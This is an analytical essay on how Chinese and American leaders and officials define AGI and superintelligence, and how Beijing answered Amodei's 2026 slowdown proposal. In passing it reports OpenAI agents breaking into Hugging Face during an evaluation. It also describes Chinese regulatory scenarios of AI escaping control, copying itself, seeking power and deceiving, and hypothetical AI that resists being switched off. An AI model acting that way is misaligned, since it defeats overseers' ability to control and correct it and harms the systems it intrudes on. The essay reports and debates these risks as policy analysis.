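The word 通用人工智能 joins 通用, "general" or "general-purpose", to 人工智能, the Chinese word for artificial intelligence. It can mean AI with the full range of human abilities, or a model that does more than one job. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese technology at CSET, told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that the term began with the first meaning. The researcher Pei Wang proposed the term for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularizing in English as AGI. Goertzel preferred Wang's word order, "general artificial intelligence", but kept "AGI" because he thought people might misread "GAI".

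通用人工智能 probably has the stronger meaning in the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which Qian cites as a sign of Beijing's interest in AGI. The plan calls for the country to "explore" paths toward 通用人工智能, which would be unnecessary if the term meant general-purpose models, since those already exist. But the plan doesn't define the term.

A corporate example from 2021 is harder to interpret. Huawei, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and a development zone in Wuhan announced a platform for 自主可控通用人工智能, which Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) translate in *Wuhan's AI Development* as "autonomously controllable AGI". 自主可控 is a stock phrase for technology that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers, though an English reader could take the translation as a promise to keep a powerful AI under control. The platform's immediate aim was to bring AI into Wuhan's industry, science and commerce,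 so the partners may have promised little more than versatile AI made in China.

Hannas and Chang think people make too much of this ambiguity. Their team has read thousands of Chinese documents on AI and finds that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. "Both sides are talking the same endgame," they told Kuo. This is good evidence that Chinese writers regard the terms as equivalent, but weaker evidence that they expect the same machine as Americans do, because a writer can add "AGI" to a sentence about hospital software, just as an American company can put it in an advertisement.

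Translators can also change a fairly clear statement. In the version of Alibaba's February 2025 earnings call that Fortune quoted, Wu called AGI the company's "first and foremost goal". ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* has him call it Alibaba's "ultimate goal". Seven months later, Wu said superintelligence would follow AGI. Someone who had read "ultimate" would think he had set a further goal, but someone who had read "first and foremost" might see no change.

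The words used for danger have the same problem. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could threaten human survival in a 智能爆发. jacquesthibs translates this as "intelligence explosion", but notes that some Chinese readers take it as a looser "intelligence burst", which doesn't have to involve AI that builds its own successors. The warning about human survival is alarming under either translation.

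### Definitions side by side

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society heard a similar definition, without the words "highly autonomous", from Chinese laboratories around the World AI Conference in July 2026. In the delegation's report (Graylin and colleagues), he writes that they define AGI as "smart enough to do human work", not as a conscious or godlike system, and that it is one of several long-term goals for them.

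Graylin doesn't name the people he spoke to or say how many laboratories they came from. His finding also doesn't fit every founder. Yang of Moonshot has called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, which suggests he doesn't see it as one goal among several. The practical definition is probably common among laboratory staff, but it may understate what some of their leaders want.

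Amodei avoids the term AGI, which he considers imprecise, and prefers "powerful AI". In *Machines of Loving Grace* he described a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could work alone on a task for days or weeks, and millions of copies could run at once, like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Qian reports that in January 2026 Amodei expected AI to become good enough at coding and research to produce the next generation of models, in a cycle that would speed itself up.

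Wu describes AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities that can do 80 percent of what people do, and superintelligence as a system that improves itself until it surpasses people. In his best-known interviews, Liang named AGI as his goal without defining it. Qian reports that DeepSeek has bet on three routes to AGI: mathematics and coding, natural language, and multimodality, meaning models that also handle images and sound. News outlets supply the missing definition themselves. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reports that DeepSeek hopes to at least double the size of every department to become a "driving force" in AGI. It defines the term as AI that exceeds human capabilities, which many people would call superintelligence.

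The table compares what each idea implies. A "no" means the speaker doesn't include the feature in the idea, though they may have discussed it elsewhere.

| Idea | Does it act autonomously? | Does it arrive in a sudden leap? | Does it give one country a decisive advantage? | Does it threaten human control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's AGI | Yes, "highly autonomous" | No | No, though Altman adds this when he speaks to Congress | No, though Altman and Brockman fear this of superintelligence |
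| Amodei's powerful AI | Yes, for days or weeks at a time | Partly, since AI speeds up its own development | Yes, if democracies or their rivals get it first | Yes, unless developers learn to understand and align it |
| Wu's AGI | Partly, since people still set the goals | No, it is a stage on a longer route | No | No |
| Wu's superintelligence | Yes, it redesigns itself | Yes, after a "singularity" | No, though only a few cloud companies could run it | He does not say |
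| Liang's AGI | He does not say | He does not say | No, though he wants China to stop following others | He does not say, but warns of "untrustworthy" agents |
| AGI as Graylin heard it described | Only as far as the work requires | No | No | Largely absent from the laboratories' priorities |

OpenAI and the Chinese laboratories agree more closely on what AGI is than OpenAI and Anthropic do. OpenAI has also presented AGI as something developers approach step by step. Milmo and Kerr (2025) reported in *‘It’s missing something’* that Altman described GPT-5 as a significant step toward AGI that still fell short of it, a description that would also have fit a Chinese product launch.

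The clearest national difference is over the advantage AGI would bring. The Wire China notes that American chief executives have linked AGI in the next few years to an existential threat to the United States' global future if China gets it first. None of the Chinese ideas in the table includes a similar claim. Some Western analysts doubt the American claim. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian research group, argues that if American laboratories achieved superintelligence, Chinese ones would probably follow closely, so a lead would matter only if it were decisive immediately. People who expect the leader's AI to improve itself in a sudden leap have more reason to believe in such an advantage.

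### Accepting AGI but not superintelligence

Jacques Thibodeau, who writes on LessWrong as jacquesthibs, has the impression that Chinese AI companies are becoming, or already are, "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they expect AI to match people but not far surpass them. He suspects that this affects how they think about risk. If he is right, that would help explain why Chinese companies pursue self-improving AI but rarely discuss losing control of it.

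At least two of these companies have named superintelligence as a goal, although Thibodeau thinks they don't accept it. Wu presented AGI as a step toward superintelligence in his September 2025 speech, and Tang had also said that Zhipu was researching superintelligence. In NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, Helen Toner of CSET says that some Chinese researchers and parts of the government have long been interested in both AGI and superintelligence, though mainly at smaller start-ups such as DeepSeek.

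A plan for self-improving AI is weaker evidence against him. Zhipu wants a "fully self-training" system, and Thibodeau reports that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Neither statement commits the speaker to superintelligence, because the gains from self-improvement can shrink with each round. In an invented example, a system starts with an ability of 100 and its first redesign adds 50 points. If each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the system never exceeds 200. If each redesign instead adds 50 percent to the current level, ten redesigns make the system almost 58 times as capable. Two developers could build the same first version while one expected a useful gain and the other expected a machine beyond human understanding.

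The word "plain" and Lin Junyang's remark at AGI-Next that progress had always been linear both fit the modest expectation better. Thibodeau's judgment therefore seems reasonable for Tencent and for many of the people Graylin met, but wrong for Alibaba's chief executive. It is unclear whether the judgment is right for Zhipu. The company has talked about superintelligence and is spending money on self-training, but its founder's recent statements concern AGI and human oversight.

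Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that AGI is less discussed in China as a turning point in human history, and names Liang and Wu as exceptions. They aren't marginal figures, since they run DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models are among China's most important. Wu fits poorly with Thibodeau's explanation of the silence about danger, because he publicly accepts superintelligence and is still optimistic about it.

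### Other routes to AGI

Researchers at CSET argue that China's state-funded institutes share the goal of AGI but are trying several ways to reach it. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* defines general AI by the ability to match or surpass people in most mental skills, from planning to creativity, and calls it a key strategic goal in both countries. Large language models have dominated the American discussion, but CSET says China also invests in brain-inspired AI, in systems that connect computers to human brains, and in "embodied" AI, which learns by interacting with the real world.

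Wuhan is the main example of the embodied approach. A Peking University institute there is developing a "large-scale social simulator", a three-dimensional virtual society of artificial agents built with data about people, groups and public services. According to Hannas and colleagues, officials would use it to predict the effects of their decisions, monitor how people move around a city and get early warnings of trouble. The AI would learn from the human activity it helped to manage, which would make it more useful to the officials.

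In an interview that Geopolitechs transcribed, the institute's chief scientist, Zhu Song-Chun, presents a simulated child called Tongtong as the first AGI agent. She began in a small room with some toys, then learned to move around an apartment, live with a virtual family and attend kindergarten. By Zhu's definition, a form of AGI already exists, but an American who heard that a Chinese scientist had built AGI would imagine something very different.

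"Control" also has a different emphasis here. Hannas and colleagues describe developers giving the AI values as they build it, partly to protect the Communist Party's priorities. These values are meant to motivate the AI to explore and to keep what it learns in line with the party's needs. An institute that worries about whether its AI shares the party's values is working on a kind of alignment, but it could worry much more about an AI disobeying officials than about what those officials tell it to do.

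The CSET account is limited evidence about companies. Much of it comes from announcements by institutes that had reason to advertise, and its writers have long argued that the United States should spend more on monitoring Chinese technology. The Wuhan institutes also don't speak for DeepSeek or Tencent. Huawei is a partner in one of the projects, but Hannas and colleagues infer its motive mainly from a jointly announced platform. Qian reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, instead contrasted China's use of AI for practical development with an American pursuit of AGI that he considered philosophical.

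Still, some company leaders describe a similar route. Zhang Peng of Zhipu says a developer first builds a "brain" that understands language and images, then gives it hands and feet. The system predicts what will happen when it acts, tries the action and uses the result to change itself. For example, it might predict that a cup will stay on a sloping shelf, see it slide off and adjust. Wu's self-improving AI also needs data from the physical world. But Qian finds no consensus among the companies. DeepSeek shows no clear interest in robots, and Zhipu is starting to invest in physical AI but treats AI that writes code as central. American laboratories, including Google DeepMind, are also building models that predict how the world responds to actions.

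An AI that improves code can test thousands of versions as fast as its chips allow, whereas a robot has to wait for physical events, such as a cup falling. Qian concludes that the Chinese self-improvement loop is larger and takes much longer to complete. She also points out that this theory is convenient for a country with many factories and too few advanced chips, just as a software-based theory is for a country with plenty of chips.

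A slower loop would give people more time to notice a problem, but it wouldn't necessarily be easier to control, because a system that keeps learning after release may behave differently from the one its makers tested. Some scientists who expect AGI to come through embodied AI also worry about extinction. CSET counts Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University among those who think embodied AI is the most likely way to reach an early form of AGI, and he signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

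### A tool or a successor

These differences matter because people fear different things from a tool and from a successor. Two executives could each plan to build an AI that can run a power company, and both could honestly call it AGI. The first might expect a very good control system and worry about hackers, faulty data and engineers losing their jobs. The second might expect an AI that will also design its own replacement and may resist being switched off. He would share all of the first executive's worries and also have to ask whether anyone will be able to correct the replacement.

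People at Chinese laboratories seem closer to the first executive. Graylin and colleagues report that the laboratories treat safety mainly as compliance with government rules, and that people close to the regulators define it as security and control of information. The Chinese word 安全 covers both "safety" and "security", and Paul Triolo, another member of the delegation, writes that in China it has more often referred to public safety and social stability. He thinks this is beginning to change, though he was describing the safety institutions more than the companies. So when a Chinese executive promises "safe" AI, he may mean that it won't produce forbidden political content.

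*Mandate of AI* (2026), an essay on Afra Wang's newsletter, describes Chinese researchers who concentrated on the technology "with almost monastic intensity" but, unlike many in Silicon Valley, did not seem to think they were responsible for the fate of humanity. This could be because they expect the technology to be a tool, or because they live in a country where the state, not a company, decides questions of that size.

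Believing in powerful AI doesn't always lead to fear of it, however. Wu expects superintelligence but has not publicly described it as dangerous, and Zuckerberg's cheerful 2025 letter about it mentioned safety only briefly. Expecting AI to become a successor to humans makes it possible to fear losing control, but that expectation alone doesn't lead someone to warn about it.

Calling a system a tool also does not make it one. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had been set to work on an evaluation, as a tool might be. A company that hoped only for AI "smart enough to do human work" could build agents that behaved the same way. Its definition would affect what it tested for much more than what the agents did.

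### The variety of American definitions

The English term "AGI" is open to the same charge of vagueness as the Chinese one. Altman has called AGI weakly defined, and the $100 billion profit test in OpenAI's leaked documents measures commercial success rather than intelligence. The view of AI as a tool is not particularly Chinese either, since IBM defended it before the Senate in 2023.

The word "superintelligence" has become even less precise in the United States. At a rally in October 2026, Trump said that AI "can become too 'super'", according to 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI*. He prefers "superintelligence" as a name for AI in general because he thinks the technology isn't artificial. The State Department has told diplomats to use "super intelligence" in all their communications, according to an email obtained by the Associated Press, while Xi's interpreters have continued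 to use the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence. An American diplomat could now use the word for a customer-service chatbot, while the Chinese speaker, Wu, used it in a more precise and more ambitious sense, for a machine that redesigns itself.

The common picture of American beliefs may also be exaggerated. A guest on the podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026) described the American goal as "some kind of almost machine god". Some people in Silicon Valley talk that way, but Amodei has criticized quasi-religious thinking about AI, and OpenAI's definition of AGI concerns paid work. Comparing the grandest American language with the most practical Chinese language shows a large national difference, but comparing Amodei with IBM would show a similar one within the United States.

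This reply refutes the strong claim that AGI means one thing in America and another in China. It is less effective against a narrower claim about the people who run the leading laboratories. Altman and Amodei define their goals differently, but by late 2026 both were describing future systems that humanity might be unable to control. Among the Chinese company leaders, Tang had come closest to describing such systems, with his warning about human oversight. Wu, whose idea of superintelligence most resembles Altman's and Amodei's, had not raised the possibility that humanity might lose control.

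## How each side answers the other's warnings

Chinese officials and academics have gone further than Chinese company leaders in naming AI's extreme dangers. In September 2024, the country's internet regulator described AI competing with humans for control, about two years before Tang warned about human oversight. In the United States, company heads give the best-known warnings, and they usually want their own government to act. So when Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, he was addressing Washington, but Chinese ministries and state newspapers answered him. They objected mostly to the measures against China that accompanied his proposal, and said much less about whether AI was dangerous.

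### Official language on losing control

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator, guides an AI safety framework that now has a new edition every year. The 2024 edition contained China's first explicit scenario of AI escaping control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. It did not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. The 2025 edition added that AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and it made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. An expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that this principle covered threats to human survival.

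The 2026 edition came out on September 14, two days after Amodei's essay, though its drafters had presumably finished most of it earlier. Mint reports that it describes AI as increasingly able to carry out tasks for people, act in the physical world and deceive. AI is already acquiring these abilities, unlike those in the earlier scenarios, which were about what it might do one day.

A government can list a danger in a framework without asking companies to do much about it. In May 2026 the CAC issued joint guidelines for AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The Straits Times describes them as a move toward more specific rules. Developers have to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behavior, and users should keep the final say over its decisions, but a company could do all of this and still build its next model as fast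 as it liked.

China's political leaders adopted similar language in 2026. In June, Premier Li Qiang told business leaders in Dalian that they could not ignore the growing risks of "losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. At the World AI Conference in July, Xi asked how people should get along with machines that begin to think, and how to guarantee safety once algorithms take part in decisions. In DigiChina's forum, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called Xi's remarks his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. In January, Xi had raised the subject only for future technologies in general.

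Two months before Amodei's essay, Xi said that AI should always be under human control. According to Mint, he then called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others, which the newspaper took as criticism of American chip controls.

Specialists disagree about how much the speech changed. Arcesati, who was unsure that China's leaders share Western worries about alignment, pointed to an essay published in the party journal *Qiushi* just before the speech. The essay seemed to define human control broadly enough to include protecting people's own judgment and power. It was probably *Let Technology Always Be a Tool for People*, a July 15 commentary under the pen name Wen Ping.

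Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a clearer shift. She wrote that safety used to come at the bottom of leaders' remarks, and that decision-makers considered the dangers of large general models distant while Chinese models lagged. As those models approached the frontier, she argued, Beijing had more reason to show foreign audiences that it shared their concerns. Lu's account applies the different-stages reading to a government and adds some strategic speech. It fits Xi better than the CAC, which described AI seeking power four months before DeepSeek released R1. The regulator probably got the idea from international AI safety research, since no Chinese model at the time behaved that way.

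In November, *Qiushi* went further than Xi had, warning about human survival and an "intelligence explosion", or "intelligence burst" in a looser translation. The difference in wording matters less because the regulator had already described a sudden leap in intelligence followed by self-replication and a search for power. The article's authority is harder to judge, since publication in *Qiushi* shows that the party's editors find an idea acceptable, but the leadership may not have adopted it as policy.

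Official phrases also spread into articles that have little to do with the danger. In Guangming Daily in November, the academics Ai Zhiqiang and Zhu Lingling quote Xi's questions and call for guarding against loss of control. But their article is about the gap between richer and poorer countries, and their remedies include AI education and better digital infrastructure.

### A Chinese argument for going slower

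Seven months before Amodei's essay, the party's main newspaper, People's Daily (2026), published an interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng said it would be better to slow down slightly and get safety right than to rush and lead humanity into disaster. The state-run English-language newspaper China Daily published the interview with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry" (*Superintelligence development*, 2026).

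Zeng's reasons were partly technical. He thought that human feedback, the main way developers now align models, would probably fail with a superintelligence. He hoped such a system would develop its own empathy and moral intuition, since values imposed from outside might not hold. He also said that one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for everyone required international cooperation.

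His interviewer, the commentator Peng Fei, said that some developed countries were pressing the accelerator to the floor. Zeng replied that developed countries with advanced technology had a greater duty to prevent reckless development. He was therefore recommending caution mainly to foreigners, as Amodei's critics would accuse Amodei of doing. Still, the interview shows that a Chinese scientist can argue for a slower pace in the official press. The same newspaper seems less likely to print a proposal that China slow down while America keeps its chips.

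Officials also warn that foreigners could use AI against China. On September 13, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, said that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten China's political system and ideology, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*. He worried that American systems could already find many software flaws and that others could use them to attack Chinese infrastructure. The Straits Times reports that he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Amodei's warning about China getting ahead in AI and Chen's warning came on consecutive days.

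Each side also tends to see danger in the other's way of releasing models. Chinese developers promote open-weight models, which anyone can download, partly because security teams can inspect them and adapt them for defense. For example, Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents, after finding the more tightly restricted American models less useful. But open models may also help attackers, because people can modify them and pass them on with little oversight.

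### What Amodei asked of Washington

The September essay's third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, depended on measures aimed at China. Amodei wanted the United States not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also wanted action against smuggling and against Chinese companies' remote use of data centers in other countries. The Indian Express also lists stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorized distillation.

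Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers to give it some of the stronger model's abilities at much lower cost. Anthropic had accused Chinese laboratories of doing this with thousands of fake accounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. American security agencies made a similar accusation in an advisory days before the essay appeared. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies used the technique.

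Amodei thought a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, so in his view a slowdown must not let China get ahead. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", so that they have room to pace development. He also promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

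A hypothetical example shows how the parts of his plan fit together. If American laboratories were nine months ahead and slowed to half speed while Chinese ones continued at full speed, the Americans would lose half a month of their lead every month, and it would be gone after a year and a half. If controls on chips and distillation also slowed the Chinese laboratories by a quarter, the lead would last three years. An American who accepts this argument and wants a longer slowdown therefore has to want stricter controls on China.

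Aschenbrenner had already made this argument in 2024. In the section of *Situational Awareness* titled "The Free World Must Prevail", he wrote that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", because developers in a tight race would abandon caution. In May 2026 an Anthropic paper suggested that tighter controls might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that this lead would help the company engage Chinese experts on safety. Anthropic had some basis for thinking that chip controls could matter. According to The Decoder, the paper includes an estimate that Huawei's chips would supply only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

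It is unclear whether a larger American lead would make Chinese experts more willing to talk. Beijing might see less point in racing if it had no realistic chance of winning, but it might also conclude that the United States had no reason to make concessions.

### Objections from Beijing and from Trump

Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said on September 14 in response that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and served nobody's interest. A harsher editorial in the state-run *Global Times* the day before had called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China, according to *The Korea Times*.

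"Containment" fairly describes those provisions, since Amodei openly wanted to slow Chinese AI. It describes the whole essay less fairly, because he also asked American companies to accept outside evaluators and limits on their own progress.

*Global Times* also interviewed three researchers, whose objections Stan summarizes. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, argued that Amodei admitted pacing would eventually need China's cooperation but wanted to restrict China's chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University observed that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary technology firm.

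Liu's remark helps explain why ministries answered a blog post. Stan writes that the Commerce Ministry treated the post as if it were White House policy and called it further proof that America was seeking technological hegemony. The Korea Times instead connects the ministry's complaints to the American advisory on distillation. In either case, Chinese officials saw the post as part of a larger American campaign.

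*China Daily* focused on motives. The Tom's Hardware article *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the newspaper as calling Altman and Musk's support for the plan "a coordinated play" to blunt China's progress, win favorable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. The newspaper compared the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing its guest list, and said that a safety framework without China could not be global. It also argued that American restrictions had failed, citing the success of DeepSeek and Kimi K3 at much lower cost.

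The charge about investors has some merit, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Action against distillation would also protect its business even if it did not make AI safer. But the club comparison leaves out Amodei's third step, which called for cooperation with China. And if the restrictions had failed, *China Daily* would have had less reason to object to them. The newspaper did not deny the danger, and it wanted the two countries to cooperate on risks that neither could manage alone. In February it had published Zeng's case for going slower.

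President Trump rejected the slowdown for the opposite reason. On the day Guo spoke, Trump wrote of "a SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, and said that only China was happy about it. He added that the United States was leading and would keep leading. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, reports that he also called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them. It also quotes his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter".

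*China Daily* therefore thought the slowdown would hold China back, while Trump thought it would help China catch up. Trump judged the slowdown mostly by its effect on American companies, and the Chinese critics focused on the controls that came with it. If both parts of Amodei's plan worked as he hoped, both countries would develop AI more slowly and the United States would stay ahead, so neither prediction would be quite right.

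Trump's answer also weakened the proposal in Beijing. Amodei could commit Anthropic to outside evaluators, but he could not promise that other American companies would slow down or that Washington would offer China anything in return, and Trump had just refused the first part of the bargain. The White House later became more open to supervising AI companies, though not to slowing them down, and Amodei wrote in November that its accord on "super intelligence" recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

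Chinese company leaders were less involved in this argument between governments. Eric Xu of Huawei did address the American debate, suggesting that Chinese developers might need to speed up to feel the risks. Tang announced his plan for self-improving AI and "extreme safety governance" in July, two months before Amodei's essay, so it was not a reply to Amodei.

### The Hong Kong forum

In early December, prominent Chinese academics discussed the proposals Amodei and Altman had published in November at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore organized the forum, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Speakers there gave reasons for rejecting a slowdown that were more technical than the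 Foreign Ministry's.

Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said "development is paramount". According to Free Press Journal, he thought regulators should not hold back progress because of any single worry and should focus on making systems trustworthy. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

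Gao's exception covers one of the things Amodei fears most, an AI that rewrites its own goals. Gao was willing to restrict such systems themselves, whereas Amodei's waiting period would only delay their use in building successors. They disagree mainly about ordinary progress, which Gao would let continue at full speed while stopping the dangerous cases. Amodei expects ordinary progress to produce those cases before anyone is ready.

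Xue Lan, the Tsinghua dean who moderated the session, cautioned that Gao's approach has a problem because companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. A regulator who restricts only the models that cross them could then act too late. DonanımHaber reports that Xue thought recursive self-improvement had already begun in the industry, but preferred to keep watching models' behavior rather than slow development. The other panelists reportedly agreed that the industry was already dealing with self-improvement.

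Gong, who wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. He said AI was an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature, and he called for compulsory reporting of incidents. This is a reasonable answer to fatalism about AI but a weaker one to Amodei, who in June had proposed a regulator modeled on America's aviation authority. Aviation regulators certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, rather than letting market forces decide when it is ready.

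A similar difficulty is that the companies hold much of the evidence. Amodei believed he was responding to evidence, namely the attack on Hugging Face and the faster progress inside American laboratories, but Anthropic had redacted much of what it showed outside evaluators about its own speedup. Gong had grounds to distrust claims he could not check, especially from people with a financial interest. Compulsory incident reports would give him some of the missing evidence, and Amodei's embedded evaluators would give him more.

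None of the three academics ran an AI company, and Gao advises the government but doesn't set its policy. Still, they took a milder position than the state newspapers did in September. They opposed a general slowdown but accepted that self-improving AI was a present concern and supported safety cooperation with the United States.

### Why the side that is behind might refuse

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute summed up Beijing's problem by asking, if the United States wants China to cooperate on frontier AI safety while restricting Chinese access to the chips that frontier AI requires, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

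The New Indian Express approaches the problem through a model of a race between two players, from a preprint by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. Their decisions depend on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control and their uncertainty about whether the prize exists. This produces four situations:

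| Situation | What the leader does | What the follower does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses |
| Trust | Prefers to pause but fears that the follower will cheat | Prefers to pause but fears that the leader will cheat |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races to catch up |
| Preemption | Races | Races |

The article places Amodei's essay in the Subversion row because he assumes that China will not stop and wants export controls to close off its opportunity. In the model, however, Subversion ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, and cutting its supply of chips does not have that effect. Saying that the winner takes everything, as Trump and Bessent did, makes agreement even harder because it makes winning seem more valuable.

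A calculation with invented numbers shows why a government might refuse a deal that would make it safer. Suppose racing would keep alive its chance to catch up, which it values at 90, while a slowdown would leave it permanently in second place, which it values at 80. It values a catastrophe at zero. If it thinks racing carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and a slowdown would halve that, racing is worth 81 (90 percent of 90) and the slowdown 76 (95 percent of 80), so it refuses. If it thought racing carried a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, racing would be worth 63 and the slowdown 68, so it would accept.

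Better terms could also change the government's answer. If the other side relaxed its export controls enough to make the slowdown worth 88 instead of 80, the government would accept even at the original 10 percent risk, since 95 percent of 88 is nearly 84. In principle, Washington could also tighten the controls until racing no longer looked attractive, but this would push China to cooperate only if cooperating brought relief from the controls. In November Amodei described his third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", so China would face the controls whether it cooperated or not.

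His defense would be that the controls are meant to make it safe for the United States to slow down even if China refuses, not to persuade China. This is consistent, and it is a good reason to keep the controls for someone who doubts that Beijing would honor an agreement, since a data center where an AI is training its successor looks much the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. But it means giving up the idea that American restraint will lead to Chinese restraint. A government that hears a rival promise both to slow down and to stay as far ahead as possible has no obvious reason to treat the promise as a concession.

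In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), a commentator on AI and education, makes a related objection. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained an overwhelming advantage. China might well become less cautious. He also asks why Amodei assumes that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. If people could lose control of such a system, building it first might not protect the winner.

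### Whether a slowdown would hand over the lead

An American who accepted all these objections could still reject an unconditional slowdown. If the United States slowed down alone and left its chips and models freely available, a Chinese laboratory could use them to catch up and become the most advanced developer, with no agreement to restrain it. Amodei's controls are meant to prevent this. Even someone who doesn't share his view of the Chinese government has reason to worry about it, because a slowdown achieves little if the work moves elsewhere.

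The size of the risk depends on why Chinese laboratories are so close behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, estimates that they trail by about six or seven months, but would trail by 13 or 14 if they could not follow American work. It compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. Besides using distillation, Chinese developers can follow American work by copying methods that American laboratories have proved, training on similar specialized data and reading what American researchers publish.

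If that is right, slowing the leader also slows the follower. ChinaTalk considers a case where American laboratories hold back finished models for an extra six months of testing. Chinese laboratories would then go about six months without new models to learn from, so the gap might stay the same or even widen. By contrast, ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated AI research to shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

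One reason is that each equal gain in ability multiplies the resources needed, as Altman had told the Senate. If, hypothetically, each step took ten times the computing power of the one before, a laboratory that gave up half its chips would lose less than a third of a step.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* made a broader version of this argument in November 2025, saying that safety rules would affect the race so little that it was unclear whether they would help or hurt the United States. It appeared before leading executives proposed limits on self-improvement, which would probably be more burdensome than the rules then under discussion.

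ChinaTalk's estimate is reassuring about delayed releases but less so about the slowdown Amodei wants. His speed limit restricts how companies use their models internally, so it falls into the category where the United States loses some of its lead. The estimate could also become outdated if Chinese laboratories learned to improve their own models enough to rely less on American ones, an ability Zhipu is paying to develop.

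ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its own companies without an agreement with China. If so, Washington would have less reason to make an American slowdown depend on Chinese consent. It could also risk offering some relief from export controls in return for Chinese restraint, although relief on chips would speed up the Chinese laboratories. Amodei rules out that trade, but the Chinese replies in September suggest that Beijing would want something like it before agreeing to slow down.

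## Whether the talk leads to shared risk norms

Leaders in both countries now name some of the same dangers, but they have agreed on few rules to handle them. Companies on both sides made similar-sounding safety promises in 2024, but only the international set included a promise to halt development. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, though in early December it was unclear whether the warning channel was working. Narrow rules like this one still look more achievable than a joint slowdown, because governments could follow them without agreeing on what AGI is or who should build it first.

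### The promises of 2024

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Zhipu was the only one of the sixteen from mainland China, though MiniMax and 01.AI joined later.

Signatories promised to assess the severe risks of their most advanced models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. Each company would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable unless reduced, and explain what it would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could keep the risk low enough, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They agreed to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

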